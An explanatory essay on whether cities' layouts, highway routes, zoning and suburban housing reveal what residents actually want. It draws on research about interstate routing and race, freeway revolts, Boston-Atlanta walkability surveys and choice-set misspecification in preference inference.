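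This greatly limits the lasting effect an accident can have. Under a constant elasticity, growing from 1,500 workers to 96,000 would make a place about 2.3 times as productive, so which places become large could matter a great deal. If the benefits stop at 1,500, the same growth would not raise productivity. A wartime contract can then determine which small county gets a factory without making much difference to the country as a whole. In simulations by Bartelme and colleagues, total manufacturing employment and welfare in 2000 were nearly the same with and without the contracts.

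A constant elasticity has trouble reproducing the fading gains in large counties, which is a good reason to prefer their assumption for manufacturing. But their result covers a single shock, and Allen and Donaldson's model also includes the lasting effect of past residents on how pleasant a place is. A near-twofold difference in welfare looks more like an upper limit than a typical loss due to history.

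If keeping their old shape does little harm, that would be a reason for an AI to leave cities as they are, but not to infer that people prefer them that way. The same is true of the QWERTY keyboard.

### Doubts about persistence studies

Some of the historical effects that economists report may not be real. Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, warn that many of these studies use data in which nearby places closely resemble each other, which can make chance patterns look like strong evidence. Suppose medieval monasteries and modern bakeries are both more common in the south of a country for unrelated reasons. Across 500 districts the two will be strongly correlated, but neighbouring districts are so similar that they provide far fewer than 500 independent pieces of evidence.

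The portage study is partly protected against this problem. Bleakley and Lin compared places within the same river basin and allowed for similarities between neighbours when calculating margins of error. They also repeated the analysis with fake portage sites further inland on the same rivers, and found smaller effects that could easily have been due to chance.

Even when an effect is real, researchers can misread its cause. They often attribute a lasting difference between two places to a lasting difference in institutions, much as an AI might attribute it to a lasting difference in values. Allen and Donaldson note that a temporary event can have lasting effects without either, because people prefer to live and work where others already do. If a town lost its main employer in 1900 and is still small, its residents may be just as interested in business as their neighbours.

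The evidence as a whole doesn't show that cities always keep their old shape. *What Future for History Dependence in Spatial Economics? (2020)* concludes only that history "(sometimes)" matters for where cities are and how large they become, and calls for better evidence on when it does.

### Which parts of a city reflect present wishes?

An AI can still learn something from a city by looking for places where people recently had a real choice. Zoning helps because, as Brooks and Denoeux explain, it usually limits how much owners may build and rarely requires them to build that much. A building well below the limit, whose owner could have built more, is better evidence of what its owner wanted than one right at the limit, which may be smaller than its owner wanted.

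| Feature of a city | Evidence of present wishes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Where the city stands | Weak | People may be there mainly because other people are |
| Street plan and transit routes | Weak | New routes often follow old ones, as they largely did when Los Angeles returned to public transit |
| New buildings at the zoning limit | Weak | The limit may date from buildings that have since disappeared |
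| New buildings well below the limit | Stronger | The owner could have built more, though high construction costs may also explain it |
| What owners build after a fire | Stronger | They have to make a new decision, and their neighbours may be rebuilding too |
| Differences in rent between similar homes | Stronger | Tenants are paying for a location now, though rents give more weight to people with more money |
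| A recent change in zoning | Stronger | Somebody had to propose it and get it approved |

The last row needs careful interpretation. About two-thirds of the Los Angeles properties whose zoning has changed since 1922 are now zoned for lower density. These changes are better evidence of deliberate choice than rules left unchanged for a century. But they show only what the people with influence over zoning wanted, and the people who would have lived in the homes these changes prevented may have had no say.

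## Whose wishes decided where highways and housing went?

Zoning can exclude people who want to move in. American highway builders of the 1950s and 1960s also overruled many people who already lived in the path of the roads. Urban interstates are useful evidence of who had influence because the federal government published maps of the expected routes before states built most of the roads. Where a road departed from the maps, somebody had usually changed the decision.

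### Who paid and who drew the routes

The Federal-Aid Highway Act of 1956 authorised 41,000 miles of interstate. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *FHWA By Day*, it set aside $25 billion in federal money for 1957 to 1969 to cover 90% of construction costs. Congress had argued mostly about how to split the cost between the federal government and the states, according to the National Archives.

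Because the federal government paid 90% of the cost, an interstate is weaker evidence that people wanted it. Suppose an urban freeway costs $100 million and brings a state's residents $30 million in benefits. The state pays only $10 million, so it gains $20 million by building a road that costs far more than it is worth. If states weighed costs and benefits sensibly, building a freeway shows only that they valued it at more than a tenth of its price. States also had few alternatives, because until 1973 they couldn't exchange their interstate money for train or bus funding.

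The idea of running these roads through city centres was older than the Act. Walter (2025), in *Interstate Highways and Urban Blight*, traces it to a 1939 report in which the federal Bureau of Public Roads described the areas around downtowns as slums and proposed clearing them for highways. In the report, the Bureau also opposed other public efforts to improve these areas, because improvements would make the land more expensive to clear.

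In 1955 the Bureau drew proposed routes for 100 metropolitan areas in a booklet called the Yellow Book. Every member of Congress received a copy and could see what their district would get. But the maps were only advisory. *Displacement and Infrastructure Provision* (Valenzuela-Casasempere, 2026) explains that state highway agencies had full authority over the final routes, which gave state and local officials room to pursue their own aims.

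Some of those aims were openly racist. *Highway Site Selection and Race* (Valenzuela Casasempere, 2023) quotes Alfred Johnson, who ran the national association of state highway officials, recalling that some city officials in the mid-1950s saw the interstates as a chance to get rid of their Black neighbourhoods. His recollection is good evidence that such officials existed, but it doesn't show how many there were or how often they got their way.

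### Who could object

Residents had little formal power at first. *Freeway Revolts! The Quality of Life Effects of Highways* (Brinkman and Lin, 2022) dates the first requirement for a public hearing to 1958, while a court opinion on Justia cites one in the 1956 Act. Either way, a hearing only required officials to listen. The court opinion concerns a suit by residents of North Nashville, a mostly Black area, who argued that Tennessee had planned Interstate 40 through their community without a properly announced hearing. The residents lost the suit, and the state built the road.

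Miami's planners first intended to build an interchange along a railway corridor, then moved it into Overtown, the centre of the city's Black community. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reports that officials held no public hearings there and that the interchange forced out more than 10,000 people. In New Orleans, according to PRRAC, a civil rights research organisation, well-connected preservationists and white residents defeated an expressway through the French Quarter, while Interstate 10 destroyed the commercial centre of Tremé, one of the country's oldest Black neighbourhoods.

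An AI looking at New Orleans today would see an intact French Quarter and a motorway over Claiborne Avenue in Tremé. It might infer that French Quarter residents cared about their surroundings and Tremé residents didn't. Tremé residents may have cared just as much but had less influence over where highways went.

Many highway officials thought that objectors had too much influence. According to the Federal Highway Administration, one complained that opponents crowded the hearings while the "great silent majority" supported the programme. That official was worried about people who didn't want a road to bypass their town, but the same problem arises at any hearing, because it records the views of whoever turns up.

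### How the freeway revolts changed the routes

Protests spread to at least 50 cities, and a federal survey counted 123 revolts between October 1967 and June 1968. San Francisco stopped building its Embarcadero Freeway partway through. Brinkman and Lin describe how federal rules gradually gave residents more say. From 1962, states had to cooperate with local governments. Environmental and historic-preservation requirements followed in 1966, and help with rehousing in 1968. A later version of the hearing law, published by Justia, requires states to consider a road's social and environmental effects and whether it fits the community's plans.

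Because nobody kept a systematic record of where the protests happened, Brinkman and Lin compared the Yellow Book with the interstates that states built. For each neighbourhood, they measured the distance to the nearest planned freeway and to the nearest completed one. If states had followed the plan exactly, the correlation between the two distances would be 1. Within ten miles of city centres, it was 0.85 for freeways open by 1957 but only 0.68 for those open by 1993. Suburban freeways stayed much closer to the plan.

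They then examined which of 14,930 neighbourhoods in 50 metropolitan areas got the roads. The first three rows below compare neighbourhoods that differed in the listed characteristic by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, in 1950. The last two compare neighbourhoods near a river or an old railway with those farther away. Each figure is the difference in the probability of having an interstate, in percentage points, with other characteristics held constant.

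| Neighbourhood in 1950 | 1955 plan | Open by 1960 | Open by 1970 | Open by 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More Black residents | +0.2 | +0.4 | +1.1 | +1.4 |
| More college graduates | −1.1 | −0.8 | −3.5 | −3.4 |
| Higher median income | −0.1 | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Near a river | +3.2 | +2.7 | +6.0 | +7.0 |
| Near an old railway | +2.8 | +2.5 | +5.4 | +6.6 |

Among social characteristics, education made the clearest difference to whether a neighbourhood had an interstate, and that difference grew over time. Some of the growth is automatic, because few neighbourhoods had an interstate in 1960 and about a quarter did by 1993, which left more room for gaps. But an analysis using odds, which mostly avoids this problem, shows the same change. A neighbourhood with one standard deviation more graduates had about 10% lower odds of having an interstate in 1960 and 22% lower odds in 1970.

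The result for race is less certain. Brinkman and Lin estimate that by 1966 an all-Black neighbourhood was about six percentage points more likely to have an interstate than an otherwise similar all-white one, but the margin of error is wide enough that the true gap could be close to zero. Income made almost no difference among neighbourhoods with similar education and racial composition.

These results are a difficulty for an AI that gives more weight to decisions made with public participation. The new rules gave every neighbourhood a formal right to be heard, yet the gap between more and less educated neighbourhoods grew. Brinkman and Lin suggest that Black and less educated residents may have been less able to use the new procedures, which required time, lawyers and some knowledge of how government works. If so, the later routes reflect the wishes of more people than the earlier ones,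 but underrepresent some groups more.

The timing fits this explanation but does not prove it. States also increasingly built roads along rivers and railways, where land was easier to assemble, and they may have chosen less educated neighbourhoods partly because land there was cheaper. The effects of land prices and political resistance are hard to separate, since a lawsuit that delays a road for ten years also adds to its cost.

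### Was it race or cheap land?

Highway builders often said they built through Black neighbourhoods because land was cheapest there. Valenzuela-Casasempere tested this by locating people's 1950 addresses and checking which homes stood where interstates later ran. He found that states demolished the homes of about 456,000 people for interstates that opened between 1956 and 1970. This is a lower bound, because he could match only about 59% of households in the metropolitan areas he studied. Walter points out that the usual figure of a million people comes from one casual estimate. A later compilation of government figures, however, gave 1 to 1.5 million for 1956 to 1976.

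People living within two kilometres of a future interstate were ten percentage points more likely to be Black than people about seven and a half kilometres away, after adjusting for distance to the city centre. Along the routes federal planners drew in the Yellow Book, the difference was less than a third as large and could have been due to chance. Those planners were also trying to keep costs down and reach city centres, so those aims alone don't easily explain why the finished roads went through more Black neighbourhoods.

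Valenzuela-Casasempere also compared neighbourhoods with similar land values. A neighbourhood with an extra 1% of its city's Black population was 0.8 percentage points more likely to get a highway, about the same effect as land worth $9,600 less in 2010 dollars. Cheap land therefore doesn't fully explain the choice of route, though he doesn't claim this proves that race caused it.

In Detroit, by contrast, the economist Chelsea Carter found that land value predicted highway routes and the Black share of a neighbourhood did not. Valenzuela Casasempere attributes part of the disagreement to what each study measured. Suppose a city has two neighbourhoods, one with 2,000 residents, 1,000 of them Black, and the other with 100 residents, all of them Black. A highway through the first avoids the neighbourhood with the higher Black share but hits the one where over 90% of the city's Black residents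 live. His measure would detect this and Carter's would not, but his is also higher in any neighbourhood that simply has more people.

Researchers also disagree about whether highways were used to segregate cities by separating Black and white areas. *White Men's Roads Through Black Men's Homes* argues that some were, and there are well-documented examples. Valenzuela Casasempere found no sign that builders did this systematically across the country. Highways were no more likely to run between neighbourhoods of very different racial composition once he accounted for where Black residents lived. An AI that learned the pattern from Birmingham or Atlanta would be wrong to assume it holds everywhere.

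### What happened in Houston

Houston provides the best case for the rival explanations. In *Houston's Freeways*, Emmett (2024) matched census records to the buildings that stood in the path of the city's freeways. About 41% of the people he could identify were Black, compared with about 20% of the county's residents. He nevertheless thinks the planners did not set out to target Black residents. They wanted roads from every direction to meet downtown, and Black neighbourhoods surrounded it. Of the Black residents in the way, 89% lived in three wards next to downtown. The planners also saved money by following railways and buying cheap property.

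Emmett points out that intent depends on who lived somewhere when officials chose the route, which could be many years before construction. Parts of the Third Ward were mostly white when planners chose the route of the South Freeway and mostly Black by the time the state built it. An AI that compared the finished road with the residents it displaced would infer a racial motive that the planners couldn't have had, at least on that stretch. The same caution applies to Brinkman and Lin's comparison, which relies on opening dates.

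But the rival explanations also involve power. Black residents lived near downtown partly because segregation kept them out of other places. Houston's 1929 city plan proposed racial districts and said that its street plan would tend to shrink the mostly Black Fourth Ward. The freeway later followed the edge of the proposed district. Money also influenced routes. The developer Frank Sharp got the Southwest Freeway rerouted through his new suburb by making land available for it.

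Federal policy had helped make the land cheap, as the Los Angeles Times' *The racist history of America's interstate highway boom* (2021) explains. From the 1930s, the federal government mapped neighbourhoods by how risky it considered mortgages there, and it gave Black neighbourhoods the lowest grade. This practice, known as redlining, discouraged investment. Only 33 of the buildings in the path of Houston's 1949 freeway plan were outside areas with the two lowest grades.

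An AI could estimate the effect of race on highway routes by comparing Black and white neighbourhoods with equal land prices. This comparison is a reasonable test of whether the route planners were biased, but it misses part of the effect of racial inequality. Discrimination also lowered land prices, and holding prices constant excludes the effect of those lower prices on the routes. An AI that wants to know whose wishes counted needs to account for that effect too.

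### Local harm and regional gain

Most people may not have opposed the interstates, since many drove and the roads saved them time. But residents beside the roads had to live with noise, pollution and blocked streets. Brinkman and Lin estimate the size of these local harms with a model of Chicago in 2000, in which people choose where to live and work. Neighbourhoods beside a freeway had far fewer residents than expected given their short commutes. From this gap, they estimate that a freeway made living beside it 18% less attractive, and that the effect nearly disappears 2.4 miles away.

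Removing all of this harm while keeping the faster journeys would be worth about 5% of income to the average resident. The gain would be largest near the city centre, and about half of it would come from letting people cross the freeway easily on short trips. Travel diaries from Detroit in 1953 and 1994 show that the number of trips of up to two and a half miles fell by 20% where a new freeway interrupted the route, according to the Philadelphia Fed.

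The 5% is the estimated benefit to Chicago of burying its freeways at no cost. It doesn't apply to never having built them, because the city would then have gone without the faster journeys. Brinkman and Lin think freeways probably brought net benefits to regions and to the country. They fault the builders for ignoring the local harm, and argue that routes farther from downtown would have been better.

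*Unequal Access* (Weiwu, 2024) uses a model of 25 cities between 1960 and 1970 to estimate that the interstates made white households 2.9% better off and Black households 1.04% worse off. White families could move to suburbs with faster commutes, while discrimination kept most Black families near the centre, where the roads did the most damage. In a simulation that gave Black households the same access to neighbourhoods as white ones, Black households gained 1% from the interstates and white households gained as much as before. The St. Louis Fed's *Arrival of Interstate Highway System Brought Housing Wealth, but to Whom?* (2022) found that interstates raised house values but that few residents of colour benefited, because fewer of them owned homes.

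An AI should therefore separate the decision to build urban interstates from the choice of routes. Because white households were a large majority, Weiwu's figures suggest that a system of urban interstates could have passed a vote in which everyone counted equally. Adding percentages across groups is crude, but the gap is large. It is much less clear that the same vote would have chosen these routes. The roads' existence may be fair evidence of what most people wanted, but the routes are better evidence of who had the power to block construction in their neighborhoods.

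The 1956 Act paid owners for their property but gave evicted tenants nothing towards moving. During the 1960s, states began to offer moving payments of up to $200 per family. Valenzuela-Casasempere finds that people who lost their homes died about a month earlier on average than neighbours who lived slightly farther from the road, and that the payments removed this difference. He estimates that each dollar of these payments brought benefits worth about $13. Officials couldn't have known about the effect on lifespans, but they knew that families needed to move. They left moving costs out of the programme largely because they feared the expense, which suggests they gave those families little weight.

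The consequences can also make the original decision look better than it was. Walter studied homes in the central parts of 35 metropolitan areas and found that those within a kilometre of an interstate were 50% more likely to be near abandoned buildings, and their residents were 43% more likely to report serious crime in the neighbourhood. Some of these areas were already poor when the roads arrived, so the highways did not cause all of the difference. But an AI looking for the least valuable land for a wider road would find much of it beside the old one, and might not account for how the old road had helped to lower its value.

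### Race and the first zoning maps

Housing rules raise the same problem. If factories stand next to a Black neighbourhood today, a map doesn't show whether the city put the factories there or Black families moved in later because rents were low.

Shertzer, Twinam and Walsh (2016), in *Race, Ethnicity, and Discriminatory Zoning*, avoided this problem by studying Chicago's first comprehensive zoning code, from 1923. They used detailed records of what stood on the land and who lived there just before the city adopted the code to compare neighbourhoods with similar buildings and businesses but different residents. The city was more likely to zone a neighbourhood for industry if more Black people or immigrants lived there. They also found early signs of exclusionary zoning, in which limits on density keep some groups out of an area.

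The comparison is persuasive because zoning couldn't yet have influenced where people lived. The comparison doesn't show why officials drew the lines as they did, and they may have considered features of the land that the records leave out. But an AI that treated the 1923 map as a summary of what Chicago's residents wanted would have to conclude that immigrants and Black families especially wanted to live beside factories.

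### Who speaks at planning meetings

Residents today have many more chances to object to planning decisions than Overtown's residents had in the 1960s. Their comments may seem like a direct way to learn what a town wants, especially for an AI that can read thousands of pages of meeting minutes.

In *Who Participates in Local Government?*, Einstein, Palmer and Glick (2019) tested how representative such comments are. They collected minutes from meetings about housing in 97 cities and towns around Boston, Massachusetts, and matched the speakers to voter records. Speakers were older than other voters, more likely to be men and long-term residents, and about 25 percentage points more likely to own their homes. Only about 15% of the speakers supported the housing project under discussion.

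The public as a whole seems less hostile to new housing than the people who speak at meetings. In 2010, 58% of Massachusetts voters chose to keep a state law that helps developers of affordable housing get around local restrictions. The comparison isn't exact, because someone can sincerely support affordable housing across the state and oppose a tall building next door. The referendum also gave each voter one vote, whereas people with a strong interest in one site do most of the talking at a meeting. Their strength of feeling is useful information, since the neighbours may have the most to lose.

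The larger gap is the people who never attend. Someone who would rent a flat in the new building probably lives in another town and doesn't know about the meeting. Comparing the speakers with the town's registered voters can't detect that person's absence, because they aren't on the voter roll either. An AI could correct for too many homeowners among the speakers by giving each renter's comment more weight, but reweighting can't recover the views of a group with no speakers.

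The complaint about a silent majority at highway hearings therefore had some merit as a point about evidence, but highway officials assumed that the people who stayed away agreed with them. In North Nashville, many stayed away because they hadn't heard about the hearing.

### Robert Moses's low bridges

People can also overestimate how much power shaped an arrangement. The most famous example concerns the bridges over Long Island's parkways, which Robert Moses, New York's most powerful builder of roads and parks, began building in the 1920s. Langdon Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) argued that Moses made the bridges too low for buses so that poor and Black New Yorkers, who were less likely to own cars, couldn't reach his park at Jones Beach. Winner took the story from Robert Caro's biography *The Power Broker* (1974), which relied on the memory of Sidney Shapiro, a longtime Moses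 aide.

Bernward Joerges disputed this in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999). The rules already banned buses and trucks from the parkways, so the low bridges excluded hardly anything that could legally drive there. Low stone bridges were also cheaper and matched the rustic style of parkways elsewhere. Buses could get to Jones Beach by other roads, and some did.

Thomas Campanella later compared bridge clearances in *Robert Moses and His Racist Parkway, Explained* (2017). The original bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway had an average clearance of about 9 feet, while those on two parkways of similar age and style north of the city averaged just over 10 feet. This supports Shapiro's account, because a general preference for low bridges doesn't explain why Moses's were lower than those on similar parkways.

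The bridges' low height is some evidence that Moses wanted to keep buses out permanently, and Caro documents his racism in other ways. But it is poor evidence that the bridges kept many people from the beach, because the ban on buses would have had the same effect whatever their height. An AI that inspected only the bridges would miss the ban. It might also notice how few poor families visited Jones Beach and conclude that they preferred to swim elsewhere.

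### Did General Motors kill the streetcar?

The other popular story is that General Motors destroyed America's streetcars to sell more cars and buses. Bradford Snell, a lawyer working for a US Senate committee, argued this in *American Ground Transport* (1974). General Motors, Firestone, Standard Oil of California and other suppliers did invest in National City Lines, which bought local transit systems and replaced many of their streetcars with buses. In 1949 a federal jury convicted the suppliers of conspiring to monopolise the sale of buses and supplies to these systems, but acquitted them of conspiring to monopolise transit itself.

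The streetcars were in trouble long before this. Many companies had contracts with cities that held the fare at five cents while wages and prices rose, and a wave of them went bankrupt around the end of the First World War. Cliff Slater argues in *General Motors and the Demise of Streetcars* (1997) that buses were replacing streetcars anyway because they were cheaper to run. National City Lines only ever owned one of the two main systems in Los Angeles, which it bought in 1945, over two decades after residents had begun switching to cars. London and Paris also got rid of their trams, though National City Lines was not involved.

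The evidence supports only the narrower claim that the suppliers broke the law to win customers and probably hastened the end of some streetcar lines. An AI that blamed them for the whole decline would overestimate how much people still wanted streetcars in 1945.

Cities held down the fares that paid for streetcars and spent public money on roads for cars. Each new driver also slowed the streetcars that shared the street. A passenger who gave up and bought a car in 1925 may have been choosing between driving in traffic and sitting in a streetcar stuck behind it, so it would be just as wrong to read the missing rails as a free choice of cars over streetcars.

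## Do people live in car-dependent suburbs because they want to?

As the streetcars disappeared, developers built more and more American neighbourhoods for people with cars, and millions of people moved in. An AI could take this as overwhelming evidence that people want to live in such neighbourhoods. Planners and economists have argued about this inference for decades. It is an unusually good test case because researchers have measured what residents want separately from where they live.

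### The argument from revealed preference

Gordon and Richardson (1997), in *Are compact cities a desirable planning goal?*, argued that most Americans live at low densities because they prefer to. Richardson and Gordon (1998), in *Prove It*, concluded that sprawl, or spread-out development, is how most people prefer to live.

Critics replied that governments had pushed people into suburbs by subsidising cars. Gordon and Richardson calculated that the 1991 subsidy was about half a cent per passenger-mile for cars and 29 cents for public transport. Adding Los Angeles-area estimates for pollution, congestion and free parking raised the figure for cars to only about 22 cents. But a subsidy per mile is a poor measure of how much governments encourage people to live in suburbs, because suburban drivers travel so many miles. At these rates, someone who drives 30 miles a day gets $6.60, while someone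 who rides a bus for five miles gets about $1.50.

Gordon and Richardson also considered the objection that local rules stop developers from building more densely. They pointed out that these rules don't apply everywhere, and that where developers had built at higher densities, the homes usually sold slowly. They were happy for developers to try more such projects but expected the effect on average densities to be negligible.

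The planning scholar Jonathan Levine thinks the rules matter much more. Many American towns set minimum plot sizes, keep shops away from homes, and require wide streets and plenty of parking. In *Harnessing the Transportation/Land-Use Relationship*, Levine (2009) asks why towns would need to protect low-density areas if everybody wanted to live in them. Developers would then have no reason to build flats there, because nobody would buy or rent them.

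*A Choice-Based Rationale for Land Use and Transportation Alternatives* (Levine, Inam and Torng, 2005) describes a case from Atlanta. In 1999 the transit agency and a telephone company planned 50 acres of offices, homes and shops around a railway station. A neighbourhood planning body voted 19 to 7 against the plan, and the version that was finally approved no longer included a 39-storey block of flats.

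Levine's argument shows that some people would probably buy or rent denser homes, but not how many. A town might ban flats because one block would annoy the neighbours, even if 95% of buyers want houses. The ban is also evidence of what the neighbours want, but for other people's homes as well as their own. Levine and colleagues add that the people who would have lived in the flats may not realise that a rule has excluded them. They find the area too expensive, buy a house in a car-dependent suburb, and may later oppose flats there themselves.

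### Boston and Atlanta

Levine, Inam and Torng compared Boston with Atlanta to test whether people get the neighbourhoods they want. Boston has many neighbourhoods that suit walking and public transport, mainly because of when it grew. Most of Atlanta's housing is in areas that developers laid out for cars after the Second World War.

The researchers divided the two regions into 1,541 small zones and described each zone by 13 measures, including population density, street layout, traffic speed, the mix of homes and businesses, and how many jobs people could reach by car or public transport. A computer program then sorted the zones from both regions together into five types, so that each type would mean the same thing in both.

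| Type | Typical location | Boston households | Atlanta households |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Central business district | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| B | Rest of the central city | 17.3% | 2.9% |
| C | Inner suburbs | 34.6% | 8.4% |
| D | Middle suburbs | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| E | Outer suburbs and beyond | 12.4% | 60.3% |

They then surveyed 1,607 people by telephone, about 39% of those they approached. Many people want both a quiet street of large houses and shops within walking distance, so respondents had to choose between them. One question asked whether they preferred a neighbourhood where people can walk to shops, even if this puts shops within a block or two of the houses, or one where shops are far from the houses, even if nobody can walk to them. Respondents also rated how strongly they felt about each choice. The researchers combined the answers into one score, which ran from a strong preference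 for walkable neighbourhoods near public transport to a strong preference for car-oriented ones.

Atlantans wanted walkable neighbourhoods less than Bostonians did. About 29% of Atlantans scored clearly on the walkable side of the scale, compared with 40% of Bostonians. About 41% of Atlantans scored clearly on the car-oriented side, compared with 29% of Bostonians. The scale compares respondents with each other, so these figures don't show how many people would move to a walkable neighbourhood if they could.

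But people with the same preferences lived in very different places. Among the tenth of respondents who most wanted a walkable neighbourhood, 83% of Bostonians lived in types A, B or C, compared with 48% of Atlantans. The researchers fitted a statistical model that predicts where someone lives from their score. The next table gives its predictions for someone who wants walkability more than 75% of the sample does and someone who wants it more than 25% do.

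| Predicted neighbourhood | Boston, wants walkability | Boston, prefers cars | Atlanta, wants walkability | Atlanta, prefers cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B or C | 66% | 26% | 27% | 5% |
| D | 28% | 48% | 36% | 28% |
| E | 6% | 27% | 38% | 68% |

An Atlantan who wants walkability is more likely to live in an outer suburb than a Bostonian who prefers cars.

In a rough calculation with the published model, differences in preferences account for only about a quarter of the gap between the cities. The average Atlantan's probability of living in type E is about 61%, and the average Bostonian's is about 10%. If the average Atlantan had the average Bostonian's score, their probability would fall to about 48%. This calculation treats each city's housing as fixed, so it leaves out any influence that residents' preferences had on what developers built.

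The model also shows how much an AI could learn from someone's address. In Boston, a person who prefers cars is about 4.5 times as likely to live in type E as a person who wants walkability. In Atlanta, they are only 1.8 times as likely, because so many people of both kinds live in type E. But an address in type A, B or C is stronger evidence in Atlanta than in Boston. People who want walkability are more than 5 times as likely as people who prefer cars to have such an address in Atlanta, compared with about 2.5 times in Boston. Walkable homes are scarce in Atlanta, so the people who live in one have probably made an effort to get it.

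### Is zoning the reason?

The comparison shows that many Atlantans didn't get the kind of neighbourhood they wanted, but it doesn't show that zoning was to blame. In *Land Use and Transportation Alternatives*, a longer report on the same research, Levine, Inam and colleagues (2002) note that they did not examine land-use rules directly. Banks may have refused to lend for unfamiliar projects, or developers may have kept building what had sold before. An AI needs to consider the cause when recommending a remedy, since changing the zoning code won't help much if the banks are the obstacle. The cause matters less when the AI is inferring preferences, because a shortage of walkable homes limits Atlantans' choices whatever produced it.

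Another explanation is that people cared more about other things. Drawing on the SMARTRAQ project's survey of the Atlanta region in the early 2000s, Chapman and Frank (2004) report in *Integrating Travel Behavior and Urban Form Data* that nearly a third of residents wanted a walkable neighbourhood with public transport, but many of them had to settle for a car-oriented one. *Atlanta study pinpoints benefits of compact growth*, in New Urban News, reports that only about one home in 20 was in a compact, walkable neighbourhood. But a project summary it quotes suggests that people gave up walkability for cheaper homes, better schools or less fear of crime.

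SMARTRAQ researchers also asked 1,455 residents what they would want to be different about their neighbourhood if they moved. The more strongly residents wanted walkability, the more change they wanted. If everyone could satisfy their preferences equally easily, people who wanted walkability would want no more change than people who wanted a car-oriented neighbourhood.

Someone who gives up walkability for a good school has made a real choice. An AI can infer from it that the school matters more to them, but not that they don't care about walking. Levine and colleagues give the example of a household that wants good schools most and a walkable neighbourhood second. If every area it can afford with good schools is car-dependent, it will choose one of those, and its choice won't reveal the second preference. The same household might get both in a city with more varied neighbourhoods.

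### What do people say they want?

Two national surveys seem to contradict each other. In Van Green's *Majority of Americans prefer spread-out communities with big houses* (2026), 55% of 8,512 American adults preferred larger houses farther apart, with schools and shops several miles away, while 44% preferred smaller houses close together, with schools and shops within walking distance. But in the National Association of Realtors' *National Community and Transportation Preferences Survey* (2026), 59% of 2,000 adults preferred a house with a small yard and an easy walk to places over one with a large yard where they would have to drive.

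The results differ partly because the Realtors surveyed only the 50 largest metropolitan areas, while Van Green's figures cover the whole country, including rural areas. The tradeoffs also differed. Van Green's walkable option came with a smaller house, whereas the Realtors' came only with a smaller yard. When the Realtors instead offered a walkable apartment or townhouse with a shorter commute, support fell from 59% to 52%.

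Earlier surveys show the same pattern. *Compactness vs. Sprawl Revisited* (Ewing, Richardson and colleagues, 2014) cites a 1999 survey by a home builders' association in which 83% preferred a detached house in an outlying suburb to a similarly priced townhouse in the city. In a 2011 survey by the Realtors, 56% chose a walkable community over a car-oriented one, but the walkable community included detached houses. Streetsblog's *Is the Realtors' Survey Really a Ringing Endorsement of Smart Growth?* (2011) notes that the same respondents prized privacy and overwhelmingly preferred detached houses. Many people seem to want both a detached house and shops nearby, so the majority preference depends on which one they have to give up. An AI that relied on one survey question could conclude either that most people prefer outlying suburbs or that most prefer walkable communities.

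People can also easily state a preference in a survey because they don't have to pay for it. In the Realtors' 2026 survey, 64% said they would spend more to live within walking distance of parks, shops and restaurants, but only 18% said they would spend a lot more. When respondents ranked six qualities of a home and its surroundings, 70% put low crime in their top two, compared with 32% for walkability.

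Richardson and Gordon distrust surveys on both sides of the debate for this reason, and would rather look at which homes people choose. But in the Realtors' survey, 62% said they drive because they don't have other options, and those people's car journeys look just like the journeys of people who love driving.

The Boston and Atlanta answers hold up fairly well against this criticism. In both cities, people who said they wanted walkability were more likely to live in walkable places, so the answers weren't meaningless. Careless answers would have weakened this link in both cities, so they don't easily explain why it was much stronger in Boston.

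Prices offer another check, because they reflect what buyers will spend to live somewhere. Ewing and colleagues cite evidence that homes in mixed-use neighbourhoods cost 40% to 100% more per square foot than homes in nearby areas with only housing. This suggests that more people want such neighbourhoods than can live in them, although small homes often cost more per square foot anyway, and richer buyers have more influence on prices. Developers have also responded. According to Streetsblog's *Atlanta's Big Turnaround in Walkable Development* (2015), half of the new property in the Atlanta region between 2009 and 2014 was in walkable urban places. Those years followed a severe housing crash and may not be typical, but that share is hard to reconcile with the negligible demand that Gordon and Richardson expected.

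The two sides have since moved closer. Richardson wrote the 2014 paper with Reid Ewing, who had argued against him and Gordon in 1997. The co-authors agree that compact housing may be in short supply and that land-use rules have contributed to sprawl. Richardson and Gordon still regard sprawl as mainly a result of market forces, but they now give the rules more weight than Ewing does, because he thinks hundreds of places have already relaxed theirs.

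### People who move to places that suit them

Travel researchers worry about self-selection, where people choose neighbourhoods that suit how they already like to travel. If keen walkers move to walkable streets, comparing neighbourhoods will exaggerate how much the streets themselves make people walk. But this sorting helps an AI infer preferences, because an address is better evidence of what someone wants if people can easily move to the places they like.

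But people also choose between cities. Someone who hates driving may leave Atlanta or never move there, and a survey of Atlantans will miss them. The survey may therefore underestimate how many people would live in a more walkable Atlanta. People may also come to like the kind of neighbourhood they already have.

Van Green's figures are consistent with both explanations. Smaller houses within walking distance of shops appealed to 61% of people in urban areas, 45% in suburbs and 29% in rural areas. Like support for the motorway, Atlantans' weaker preference for walkability may therefore result partly from the city they live in.

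### Which mistakes about people's options do harm?

An AI that treats every suburban home as a free choice is wrong about people's choice sets. Freedman and colleagues sorted such mistakes into five classes, based on whether the best option was available to the person or only on the AI's list, and whether that list leaves out real options, adds options the person never had, or does both.

They tested each class 24 times in small simulated worlds and measured the robot's regret, which is how much worse it did than it would have with the correct list. A negative number means the mistake helped.

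| Class | Could the person choose the best option? | Mistake in the robot's list | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Leaves out real options | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | Adds options the person lacked | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Both | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | Adds options the person lacked | 0.228 |
| B3 | No | Both | 2.059 |

There is no class B1, because a robot whose list only omits options can't have added the best one. The median regret was zero in every class, and the average for B3 is high because of a few cases with very large regret, the worst almost 25.

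Swapping the robot's list with the person's real one turns an A1 mistake into an A2 mistake with exactly the opposite effect. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average regret is zero when the two mistakes are equally likely and the person would choose the same thing from either list.

Freedman and colleagues don't discuss cities, but we can apply their classes to Atlanta. Suppose an AI assumes that everyone there could have had an affordable, walkable home near a good school. For a resident who wants a big garden and likes driving, this is an A2 mistake and does little harm, because they would have turned the walkable home down anyway. For a resident who would have taken the walkable home if it had existed, it is a B2 mistake, and the AI will conclude that they rejected what they most wanted. The AI could therefore be right about most Atlantans, and look accurate on average, but be wrong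 about the people the city serves worst.

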